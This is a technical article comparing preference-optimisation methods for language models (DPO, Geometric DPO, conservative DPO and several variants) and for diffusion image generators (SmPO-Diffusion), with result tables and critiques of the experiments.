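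They fitted a reward function with each of the three losses and calculated the resulting policy, which is the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the fitted reward. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy had its highest peak in a low-reward region because so much of the original data lay there. DPO and Geometric DPO put more probability on high-reward actions. The difference matters because developers often run language models with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

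The example is sound, but a smaller β can fix the problem without abandoning matching. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary output a probability of 0.6 and a better one 0.1, and the better output's reward is exactly 1 higher. With β = 1, as in the bandit, the reweighted values are 0.60 and 0.27, so the ordinary output still ranks first. With β = 0.5 and the same rewards, they are 0.60 and 0.74, so the better output ranks first. Losses that exaggerate the reward gaps have much the same effect as a smaller β, which is probably why DPO and Geometric DPO did well. The bandit is therefore a reason to pair matching with a smaller β, at least when the model will run greedily.

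### Geometric DPO on language models

The same researchers compared the losses on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. Much of the evidence comes from Plasma Plan, a task in which the model turns a goal such as "see a movie" into a list of steps. They built about 60,000 training pairs, each with one plan written by a person and one by the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L then supplied the preference probabilities. The binary labels for DPO came from these probabilities, so every method was trained on preferences from the same model.

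Two further sets contain more contested pairs. The skewed set leaves out pairs with p of 0.8 or more, and the stairs set has fewer pairs at higher values of p. Three other tasks used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. PaLM 2-L compared each trained model's answer with one that PaLM 2-L had written, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

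| Training data | Starting model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 47.7% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |

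Geometric DPO scored highest in every row, beating DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Its lead over conservative DPO was much larger on the planning tasks, and reached 18 points on the skewed set, where every matching target is low. On the Reddit and Harmless data, conservative DPO did about as well as DPO. Against plans written by GPT-4, Geometric DPO won 72.4% of comparisons on Plasma Plan, compared with 66.2% for DPO and 35.7% for conservative DPO.

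The ranking held on all three planning sets when the researchers switched to Gemma models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. It changed when they trained PaLM 2-XS on the Helpful and Harmless sets together, which reward conflicting behaviour. In that test, conservative DPO beat DPO by one to two points, although Geometric DPO still did best.

The methods ranked differently on accuracy at recognising the better plan. The researchers used each model's margin to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs that, like those in training, compared a plan by PaLM 2-L with one by a person. Its accuracy dropped to 61.6% when the other plan came from GPT-4 and to 66.3% when it came from GPT-3.5. Geometric DPO's accuracy dropped less. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy even though it wrote the worst plans of the three, a mismatch also seen in the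 bandit experiment.

During training, the margin grew fastest under DPO, which lowered the probability of both winners and losers. Conservative DPO changed these probabilities least, and Geometric DPO fell in between. The researchers describe this as suppressing over-optimisation, but the curves show only that the margin grew more slowly, not whether quality had peaked. The Geometric DPO loss also allows late growth, so the margin could still increase in a longer run.

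The results with label noise were more modest. When the researchers reversed 30% of the Plasma Plan labels, DPO's win rate fell by 3.6 points, Geometric DPO's by 4.4 and conservative DPO's by 5.3. Geometric DPO kept its lead but was no less sensitive to the noise than DPO. *ROPO* cites a much larger effect, in which a 10% rise in the noise rate could cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

They also ran versions in which the model generated new pairs during training, labelled either by a separate reward model or by the model's own implied preference probability. Geometric DPO did best with both kinds of label. Conservative DPO cannot learn when the model labels its own pairs, because p then equals σ(h) at every step, which makes its gradient factor zero.

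### Why the comparison does not settle the question

The β settings favour Geometric DPO. The researchers tried several values for DPO and Geometric DPO on Plasma Plan, but they report no such search for conservative DPO, which they ran at DPO's value of 0.1. Conservative DPO's main fault seems to be that it moves the policy too little, so a smaller β is the obvious thing to try. At p = 0.70, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.03 would raise its target for D from 8.5 to 28.

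Only the Reddit experiments used the same β, 0.5, for all three methods. In those experiments, geometric DPO led conservative DPO by 2.1 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this gap could be due to chance.

The IPO results help separate the effect of weighting from the effect of having no ceiling on the margin, because all versions of IPO have finite targets. Geometric IPO still beat soft-label IPO on every task, with win rates of 58.7% versus 55.2% on Plasma Plan and 87.2% versus 81.9% on Harmless. This suggests that weighting can help even when the margin cannot grow without limit. But the researchers again used different settings, halving the penalty strength for Geometric IPO, which doubled its target.

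The choice of judge matters more. PaLM 2-L supplied the training labels, chose which saved version of each model to test, wrote the opposing answers and judged the results. A p of 0.6 here means that one judge slightly prefers a plan, not that 60 people out of 100 do, and no label contradicts the judge's usual choice. The test also counts a narrow win as a full win. Training a model towards the judge's favourite in every pair is therefore close to the best strategy, and a method gets no credit for preserving a 60-to-40 split.

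Scoring the methods by the judge's average probability instead of its wins narrows the gaps between them. On Plasma Plan, the averages are 64.8% for Geometric DPO, 63.9% for DPO and 60.3% for conservative DPO. People agreed with the judge, PaLM 2-L, on 81.3% of 861 plan comparisons, so it is a fair stand-in for majority opinion, but this is little evidence of whether its probabilities reflect how much people disagree.

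The researchers trained each setting only once. They report statistically significant gains, but a test on the outputs of one run cannot measure how much a second run would differ. The ranking was the same across tasks and base models, so the large gap between Geometric DPO and conservative DPO is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of about two points between Geometric DPO and DPO could more easily be due to chance.

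### Matching human vote counts

Experiments with human votes favour matching. Cho and colleagues trained models with the conservative DPO loss, using their vote-based estimate of p for each pair. They compared this method with DPO, conservative DPO at a constant smoothing rate, and robust DPO, all at β = 0.1. The data were Reddit comments with their scores, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's outputs with those of its starting model. The Alpaca Farm columns cover 805 instructions from outside the training data.

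| Loss | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit | Pythia 2.8B, Alpaca Farm | LLaMA 7B, Reddit | LLaMA 7B, Alpaca Farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, constant 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| Conservative DPO, constant 0.3 | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 50.4% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 28.1% |
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.3 | 50.2% | 49.9% | 39.6% | 26.6% |
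| Matching with vote counts | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

The large gains are all on LLaMA 7B, where DPO left the model well below its starting point. Matching mostly prevented that damage. The length-corrected Alpaca Farm win rate with matching was 49.6%, no better than the starting model, compared with 24.2% for DPO. The margin levelled off under matching but kept growing under DPO.

Vote counts account for only part of this improvement. Constant smoothing of 0.3 raised the LLaMA win rate on Alpaca Farm from 32.7% to 52.1%, and using the votes added another 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 on each figure. On Pythia, where DPO did not collapse, constant smoothing made the results worse, while using the votes made them slightly better than DPO's. Robust DPO did worse than DPO on LLaMA at both flip rates, as one might expect, since its loss pushes harder on each label.

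On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores replaced votes, matching raised Pythia's win rate on prompts from the data set from 50.1% to 57.4%. On Alpaca Farm it beat DPO before the length correction, 56.9% to 53.9%, but lost after it, 56.6% to 58.1%. Output length is a check on what the models learned. Clear winners in UltraFeedback were shorter than narrow ones, and matching produced answers about half as long as DPO's. In the Reddit data clear winners were longer, and matching produced longer answers.

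Cho and colleagues did not test Geometric DPO, and they held β at 0.1 for every method. If a larger β had kept DPO from collapsing on LLaMA, matching's advantage would have been smaller. The vote experiments may therefore have let DPO move too far from the reference model, while the Geometric DPO experiments may have kept conservative DPO too close to it. Nobody has yet compared matching and weighting on the same human votes with β tuned for each.

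### Adding a target to the ranking

A developer can also combine matching with the original label. Viano and colleagues assume that each pair comes with a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the winner is. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, minimises this loss:

−log σ(h) + ( rating gap − h )² / (2V)

The first term is ordinary DPO and the second is reward model distillation. V is the assumed variance of the ratings, so a small V means the developer trusts the ratings. With a rating gap of 1, the best margin is about 1.2 for V = 1 and about 2.1 for V = 10. Unlike pure matching, the method lets the margin exceed the rating gap, but the squared term stops it from growing without limit.

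Their other main method, RDPO, subtracts a scaled rating gap from the margin inside the DPO loss. This pushes the model's margin up to the gap suggested by the ratings and then beyond it, with no upper limit. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate and ML-RDPO the second highest. Both beat DPO and pure distillation, so the binary ranking still improved results when the ratings were available.

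The theory explains why ratings help most on clear pairs. When the true gap is large, almost every label favours the winner, so binary labels reveal little about the size of the gap. The known guarantee for DPO worsens exponentially with the range of rewards, but using accurate rating gaps avoids this. Ratings with large errors would not provide this benefit.

### A temperature for each pair

In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) revisited the idea behind Geometric DPO, which amounts to a separate β for each pair. They asked three language models to rate how large the difference between the two answers was, and how certain. They multiplied the two ratings and mapped the product to a β between 0.03 and 0.3, then ran ordinary DPO on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs.

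They prove that this differs from multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight, because β also changes how quickly the gradient fades. The same proof applies to Geometric DPO, where contested pairs start with smaller gradient factors than clear pairs but have larger ones as margins grow. Multiplying the DPO loss by 2p − 1 would instead keep the ratio between the two factors the same at every margin, so the factor for contested pairs would always be smaller.

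The results on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, were close to those of DPO with one well-chosen β:

| Model | Before training | Random β per pair | DPO, best of three β values | All annotators combined | Best annotation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.0% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | not reported | 32.6% | not reported | 31.2% |
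| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The annotations carried information, since setting β from them beat setting it at random wherever He and colleagues tested both. But the combined scheme fell slightly short of tuned DPO on all three models with results. The best scheme won on two of four models, and He and colleagues picked it from many candidates using the same benchmark. Per-pair temperatures may save a developer the search for a good β, but here they did not clearly improve on a tuned β.

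### Correcting the label during training

Another approach changes labels that are implausible under the model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the vote experiments, treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares each pair's margin with the recent average. A high margin suggests that the label is correct, a low one suggests that it is reversed, and one near the average suggests that the pair is a tie.

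The training loss blends three terms according to these weights. The term for correct labels is the DPO loss, and the term for reversed labels is the same loss with the outputs swapped. The term for ties is log(1 + e^|h|), which is smallest when the margin h is zero. At h = 2, the tie term pulls the margin toward zero with a factor of 0.88, compared with 0.38 for conservative DPO at p = 0.5. For pairs with unclear weights, training stays close to ordinary DPO.

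PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 60.5% across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Conservative DPO with constant smoothing beat DPO in only 3 of the 21 comparisons that included it. An open reward model judged these tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers instead, PLC-DPO's win rate was 56.75%, barely above the 56.50% of ROPO, its strongest rival in that test.

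PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties, meaning pairs of equally scored answers. Natural disagreement between people affected the method much less. In a data set with several human labels per pair, the average tie weight was 0.081 where people agreed, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most called the pair a tie.

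Reversing labels contributed more than recognising ties. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average win rate was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the tie option and 51.6% without the option to reverse. With 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, a reversed pair received a higher reversal weight than an untouched one about 73% of the time. The weight is therefore useful but far from reliable, and the method cannot distinguish a mistaken label from an accurate record of an unusual preference.

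## From reward scores to training weights in image generators

SmPO-Diffusion applies the geometric-averaged loss to image generators. The loss needs a likelihood for each finished image and a preference probability for each pair, but image generators do not provide the likelihoods, and image preference data usually contain only one person's choice per pair. Lu and colleagues replace the likelihoods with denoising errors, as the earlier method Diffusion-DPO does, and compute the preference probabilities from a reward model's scores. They also change which noisy images the loss uses, and this change would work with binary labels too.

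### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, developers mix an image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t × x₀ + √(1 − α_t) × ε

The number α_t falls from nearly 1 at the lightest noise level to nearly 0 at the heaviest, where almost nothing of the image remains. At α_t = 0.25, the mixture contains the image at 0.5 of its full strength and the noise at 0.87. A neural network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt, and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the denoising error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and real noise.

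To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. Standard models typically take about 50 steps (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, *ReNoise*, 2024). Most current generators work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, so each step takes less computation.

A diffusion model has no equivalent of a language model's token-by-token log-probability. Countless paths, or sequences of noisy images, could end in the same finished image, and the image's probability is the sum of all these paths' probabilities. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to using DPO with diffusion models, since it is impossible to sample every path that leads to an image. The probability of one complete path is much easier to compute, because each denoising step follows a Gaussian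 distribution whose mean is computed from the network's prediction. The path's log-probability is therefore a sum of known terms.

### Denoising errors in place of likelihoods

Wallace, Dang and colleagues used this fact in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced Diffusion-DPO. They assigned the reward to the whole path and penalised departures from the reference model's paths. The divergence between paths is at least as large as the divergence between finished images, so the penalty still keeps the model close to the reference. The derivation of DPO then works as before, with the log-ratio of a path in place of the log-ratio of a text.

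A path's log-ratio is a sum over all T denoising steps, and computing every term for every training pair would be slow. Training can instead replace the sum with the term from one random step, multiplied by T. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the resulting loss is on average at least as large as the loss for the whole path. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on that loss, using a single noise level for each update.

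That leaves the choice of noisy images. The derivation calls for the ones the model would have passed through on its way to the finished image, but nobody can sample those exactly. Diffusion-DPO instead adds fresh random noise to the finished image, just as ordinary training does. With this substitution, the comparison of Gaussian steps reduces to a comparison of denoising errors, and the margin becomes:

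h = βTω × [ (reference error − trained error, on the winner) − (reference error − trained error, on the loser) ]

Here ω is a weight that depends on the noise level. Each round bracket measures how much better the trained model is than the reference model at denoising one of the images. Suppose the reference model's errors are 0.100 on the winner and 0.090 on the loser, and the trained model's are 0.099 and 0.0905. The trained model is then better by 0.001 on the winner and worse by 0.0005 on the loser. If βTω is 1,000, the margin is 1.5 and the implied preference probability is 0.82.

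As with language models, the margin does not determine what happens to either output. If the winner's error rose to 0.101 and the loser's to 0.0925, the margin would still be 1.5, even though the model had become worse at denoising both images.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 soon applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models. Its loss uses the same preference label at every noise level, a simplification that SmPO-Diffusion keeps. As Liu and colleagues point out, however, early and late denoising steps influence different aspects of an image. If someone prefers an image for its composition but dislikes its texture, the loss still treats that image as preferred at every step.

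### One user's choice per pair

The labels in SmPO-Diffusion come from PickScore, a reward model for images. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained it on choices they collected through a public web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and either picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The choices therefore came from the people who wanted the images rather than from paid workers.

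The training set for PickScore had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users, or about 133 each. A later version of the data set is larger and still in use. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for generators that need only a few steps, lists 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the group behind SmPO-Diffusion, gives the same figures after discarding the roughly 12% of pairs with no clear preference. Discarding these ties makes little difference to SmPO-Diffusion, since geometric averaging would give them a weight of zero if the reward model recognised them as ties.

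PickScore builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn texts and images into vectors. An image's score is the inner product of its vector and the prompt's, multiplied by a learned number T (unrelated to the T denoising steps above). Given two images, the softmax of their scores is the predicted probability that a user picks each one, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Training compares this prediction with a target of 1 for the chosen image and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each in a tie.

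On held-out pairs, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing. A prediction earns half a point when either it or the label is a tie, but not both. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Their score shows how much of a choice depends on information missing from the prompt and images.

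### From two scores to a preference probability

Lu and colleagues score both images of a pair with PickScore and make the higher-scoring image the winner, even if the user chose the other one. The user's choice therefore has no direct influence on the loss. Keeping the user's winner and letting p fall below 0.5 would give the same result, because swapping the images reverses the sign of both h and 2p − 1. The choice affects the loss only indirectly, because PickScore was trained on it and on half a million others.

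Overturning a label is sensible if the user's taste was unusual and the aim is to please most people, but not if the user noticed that the losing image left out part of the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues observed that PickScore often picks more attractive images than the original CLIP does, and that these are sometimes less faithful to the prompt. The overturned labels may therefore share a bias towards attractiveness, which averaging over many pairs would not remove.

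The next step scales each score using the lowest and highest scores in the data set:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A softmax of the two scaled scores then gives p. For two images, this is the logistic function of the scaled gap, the winner's scaled score minus the loser's:

p = σ( scaled gap )

Every scaled score lies between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and p cannot exceed 0.73. It reaches that limit only when a pair contains the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images in the data set. For other pairs p is usually far lower, even if everyone would prefer the winner.

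The scaling also discards T, the number learned in PickScore's training to match its probabilities to people's choices. Multiplying every score by T multiplies the gap and the range equally, so T cancels. Suppose the scores in a data set span 16 units on PickScore's own scale. A pair with a gap of 3.2 would have a probability of 0.96 by PickScore's own formula, but its scaled gap is 0.2, which gives 0.55. PickScore's own probabilities may be poorly calibrated, but training fitted them to people's choices. The scaled gap measures how far apart two scores are relative to the range of the data set, so the probability computed from it is not an estimate of the share of people who prefer one image to the other.

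Those extremes come from just two images. If one outlier doubled the range, every scaled gap would halve. A gap of 0.2 would become 0.1, and that pair's p would fall from 0.55 to 0.525, though nothing about the pair had changed. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the extremes would make the scale more stable.

### What gamma does to the weights

With probabilities so close to 0.5, the factor 2p − 1 from geometric averaging would be tiny for almost every pair. SmPO-Diffusion compensates with the sensitivity factor gamma (γ), set to 10:

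L(h) = −log σ( γ(2p − 1)h )

The table below compares the resulting preference weights with those Geometric DPO would assign using PickScore's own probabilities. It assumes the 16-unit range from the example above.

| Scaled gap | p in SmPO-Diffusion | Preference weight, γ = 10 | PickScore's own p | Weight in Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
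| 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.4 | 0.9997 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.6 | over 0.9999 | 1.0 |

Geometric DPO's weight never exceeds 1, but SmPO-Diffusion's can. Pairs with a scaled gap above 0.2 get more weight than under binary Diffusion-DPO at the same β, up to 4.6 times as much, while pairs with a smaller gap get less.

The logistic function is almost straight over this range, so the preference weight is at most 8% below 5 times the scaled gap. SmPO-Diffusion is therefore nearly equivalent to skipping the probability calculation and giving each pair a β proportional to its score gap.

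Placing γ inside the logistic function would have kept the weights tied to probabilities. If p were σ(10 × scaled gap), the weights for the four gaps in the table would be 0.24, 0.76, 0.99 and 1.0. Narrow gaps would count about as much as they do now, and wide ones would level off at 1, the weight in ordinary DPO.

As in Geometric DPO, with a larger weight a pair's updates start stronger but fade sooner. The table shows the gradient factor at three margins and the margin at which the loss falls to 0.05. The row with a weight of 1.0 is binary Diffusion-DPO.

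| Preference weight | Factor at h = 0 | Factor at h = 1 | Factor at h = 3 | Margin for a loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.080 | 11.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 3.0 |
| 2.4 | 1.22 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 2.31 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.6 |

At the start, the gradient from the clearest pair is about 18 times as large as the gradient from the contested pair, which has a weight of 0.25. By h = 3, the clearest pair's gradient has fallen almost to zero, while the contested pair's is still two thirds of its initial size. If each pair had its own parameters and training ran long enough, the clearest pairs would end with the smallest margins, but in practice their large early gradients probably matter more.

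The loss depends on γ and β only through their product, so raising γ from 1 to 10 has the same effect as raising β tenfold. Raising γ also leaves the ratio between any two pairs' weights unchanged. Searching over γ at a fixed β is therefore equivalent to searching over β.

This complicates any comparison with Diffusion-DPO at the same β. If most pairs have a scaled gap near 0.05, SmPO-Diffusion trains the typical pair with a quarter of Diffusion-DPO's effective β. If most gaps are near 0.5, it trains the typical pair with more than twice Diffusion-DPO's effective β. Small weights are probably more common, because two images made for the same prompt usually score much closer together than the best and worst images in the whole data set. The mix of small and large weights depends on the distribution of gaps and on the scores of those two extreme images.

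### Whether PickScore can recover variation between people

Lu and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that preferences vary from person to person and that a binary label is too coarse to represent them. PickScore was trained on data in which only one person judged each comparison, but it could still learn how opinion divides. A model that averages over many similar pairs can learn what share of users favour bright colours over muted ones, even if no two people judged the same pair.

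PickScore's training ran for 4,000 steps with 128 examples each. These 512,000 examples were less than one pass through the data, so the model had little opportunity to memorise individual choices. Its scores therefore mostly reflect patterns that recur across pairs.

A tie has the same effect on PickScore's training as half a vote for each image, which hides part of the variation. Indifference and an even split both lead to a score gap near zero, so SmPO-Diffusion largely ignores the pair in either case.

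Checking PickScore against real vote shares is difficult because the data contain few repeated judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates shares from Pick-a-Pic by pooling the choices for each prompt and pair of generators, leaving out ties. A nontrivial fraction of the comparisons were so close that they would need many votes to settle. But two generators produce many different images for one prompt, so an even split may mean that each generator sometimes produced the better image. The choices may also all come from the user who wrote the prompt, so these shares are a poor guide to how much people disagree about a particular pair of images.

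Better evidence comes from the data set's anonymous user identifiers, which PickScore does not use. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, trained a model to score images on 50 visual dimensions, then fitted separate weights over those dimensions for each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. In a test on 50 held-out choices per user, personal weights predicted about 77% of the choices, compared with about 70% for one set of weights shared by everyone. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points whether a user had supplied a dozen training pairs or more than sixty.

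Some of the variation in Pick-a-Pic is therefore stable personal taste, which a single score per image cannot represent. The size of the gain is less certain. The application keeps a winning image on screen for the next comparison, so a user's training and test pairs can share an image unless the researchers split the data by prompt. The test also covers only people who made more than 60 choices, and occasional users may differ.

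Bai and colleagues also used the personal weights to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards each user's taste. GPT-5.5, given examples of the user's past choices, picked the personalised images over the ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. PickScore scored them higher in only 47.6%. The users did not judge the images themselves, but the result fits how PickScore works. It estimates what appeals across the whole user base, so an image that suits one person better need not score higher.

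The probability in SmPO-Diffusion is best read as a measure of how clearly one image beats another in users' pooled preferences. It can separate an obvious failure from a near-tie, but it doesn't show which users would prefer the losing image.

### Which noisy images the loss uses

The other component of SmPO-Diffusion, ReNoise inversion, concerns the step in Diffusion-DPO's derivation where random noise replaces the model's own path. Suppose the preferred image in a pair shows a red bicycle. Diffusion-DPO adds heavy random noise to it and measures how well the model predicts that noise. If the model started from this noisy image and removed noise in its usual way, it might produce a blue bicycle or one facing the other way, so the noisy image may not be on the path the model would take to generate the original picture.

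In *InPO*, Lu and colleagues call random noise a rough approximation, and in *Inversion-DPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) say it causes large estimation errors. But diffusion models are trained on randomly noised images, so their predictions on such images are reliable, and fresh noise at every update covers many possible paths. Inversion loses this variety, but its noisy images are closer to the path the model would take.

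Inversion relies on a sampling method called DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models. At each step, DDIM uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level. It can run without adding new randomness, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. This makes it possible, in principle, to start from the image and retrace the path towards the noise.

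A denoising step uses the network's prediction for the noisier image to produce a cleaner one. Reversing the step exactly requires that same prediction, which can't be computed without the noisier image one is trying to recover. Ordinary DDIM inversion instead uses the prediction for the cleaner image, on the assumption that the two predictions are nearly equal. This works well when the steps are small. Garibi and colleagues found that it can fail on highly detailed images, on images with large smooth areas and with certain prompts.

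ReNoise improves the estimate by repeating the step. The first estimate of the noisier image is closer to the true one than the cleaner image was, so the network's prediction for it should be better too. ReNoise goes back to the cleaner image, repeats the step with the new prediction to get a second estimate, and continues in the same way. For example, suppose z must satisfy z = 1 + 0.2z, which makes it 1.25. Putting a starting value of 1 into the right-hand side gives 1.2, which is the equivalent of DDIM inversion. Repeating the calculation with each new value gives 1.24 and then 1.248.

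Repeating the estimate in this way is not guaranteed to converge in general, although it did in the researchers' tests on images. Successive estimates can also move away from the answer before returning, so the original method averages several of them at each step.

SmPO-Diffusion uses a much shorter version. To find a noisy image for the loss, Lu and colleagues take nine DDIM inversion steps from the finished image and then apply a single ReNoise step. DDIM inversion assumes small steps, so taking only nine makes some correction at the end worthwhile. They do this for both the winner and the loser, then compute the denoising errors on the resulting noisy images. The preference weight multiplies the margin as before.

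The retraced path is still an approximation, partly because many of the training images were made by models other than the one being trained. Pick-a-Pic contains images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and several variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The model being trained may have no path that ends exactly at an image made by another model.

This procedure does not depend on p. *InPO* and *Inversion-DPO* both use inversion with binary labels, and a developer could also combine PickScore's preference weights with random noise. SmPO-Diffusion therefore differs from Diffusion-DPO in two ways, and only tests that switch on each component separately can show which of them helped.

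Inversion also adds computation to each update. Diffusion-DPO needs four network passes per pair, one by the trained model and one by the reference model on each image. Nine inversion steps and a correction add ten passes per image, which brings the total to 24 per pair. The added passes only locate a noisy image and need no gradients, so they take less computation than the passes that update the trained model. Even so, the method saves computation overall only if training needs far fewer updates.

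## What the image experiments show

SmPO-Diffusion needed far less training than Diffusion-DPO. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, the older SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on the 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic. SD1.5 took 41 GPU hours, compared with 205 for Diffusion-DPO, and SDXL took 151, compared with 976. Inversion adds computation to each update, so SmPO-Diffusion must have processed less than a fifth as many pairs. Lu and colleagues attribute the shorter training to better modelling of preferences and better estimates of the model's path. They do not show how Diffusion-DPO would have scored after an equally short run.

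### Scores against other methods

The main test used 3,200 prompts from HPDv2, a data set of human image preferences, and 1,632 from Parti-Prompts, a collection of deliberately varied and difficult prompts. Five automatic models scored the images. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward were trained on human choices. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates attractiveness without using the prompt, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt.

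The comparison included supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred images, and two other preference methods. Diffusion-KTO uses a psychological model of how people value gains and losses, and MaPO works without a reference model. The table gives median scores on the HPDv2 prompts.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
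| SD1.5 before training | 20.83 | 23.61 | −0.08 | 5.39 | 34.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.64 | 28.60 | 0.74 | 5.73 | 36.24 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.19 | 5.53 | 35.58 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.54 | 28.28 | 0.71 | 5.69 | 35.92 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.89 | 5.83 | 37.19 |
| SDXL before training | 22.75 | 28.45 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 38.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.17 | 28.39 | 0.76 | 5.99 | 37.66 |
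| Diffusion-DPO | 23.13 | 30.06 | 1.18 | 6.11 | 38.86 |
| MaPO | 22.81 | 29.11 | 1.22 | 6.31 | 38.17 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 23.62 | 32.53 | 1.33 | 6.26 | 38.88 |

SmPO-Diffusion scores highest in every comparison except on the aesthetic predictor for SDXL, where MaPO leads. The results on Parti-Prompts and the Pick-a-Pic test prompts show the same pattern.

Diffusion-DPO is a weak baseline on SD1.5. Supervised fine-tuning beats it on all five scorers, and on HPSv2.1 it beats it by 3.49 points, compared with 4.20 for SmPO-Diffusion. Pick-a-Pic's images are generally better than SD1.5's and worse than SDXL's, so fine-tuning on them improves SD1.5 but harms SDXL. SDXL is therefore the harder test. On SDXL, HPSv2.1 scored SmPO-Diffusion's image above Diffusion-DPO's for 87% of prompts and PickScore did so for 77%, but CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, did so for only 50.5%.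 Judged by these scores, SmPO-Diffusion made images more appealing but did not make them match the prompt better.

### How much of the gain comes from smoothing

An ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time, separates smoothing from the change in noisy images. Lu and colleagues ran it on SD1.5 with the HPDv2 prompts. They started from Diffusion-DPO, replaced random noise with inversion, added the ReNoise correction and finally added the preference weights. On HPSv2.1, the score rose from 25.11 to 28.71, then 29.01, then 29.31. Smoothing supplied 0.30 of the total gain of 4.20, or about 7%. Its share was larger on the other four scorers:

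| Scorer | Gain from inversion | Gain from ReNoise | Gain from smoothing | Smoothing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 27% |
| HPSv2.1 | 3.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 7% |
| ImageReward | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 16% |
| Aesthetic | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 15% |
| CLIP | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 29% |

Most of SmPO-Diffusion's advantage on SD1.5 is not evidence for soft labels, because more than half of the gain on every scorer comes from inversion, which does not use preference probabilities.

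These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. When two changes correct the same weakness, the gain they share is attributed to the one added first. Smoothing was added last, so its gain could have been larger if they had added it directly to Diffusion-DPO. It could also have been smaller, if preference weights help only once the noisy images are accurate. A run with smoothing and random noise would show which is true, but the ablation does not include one.

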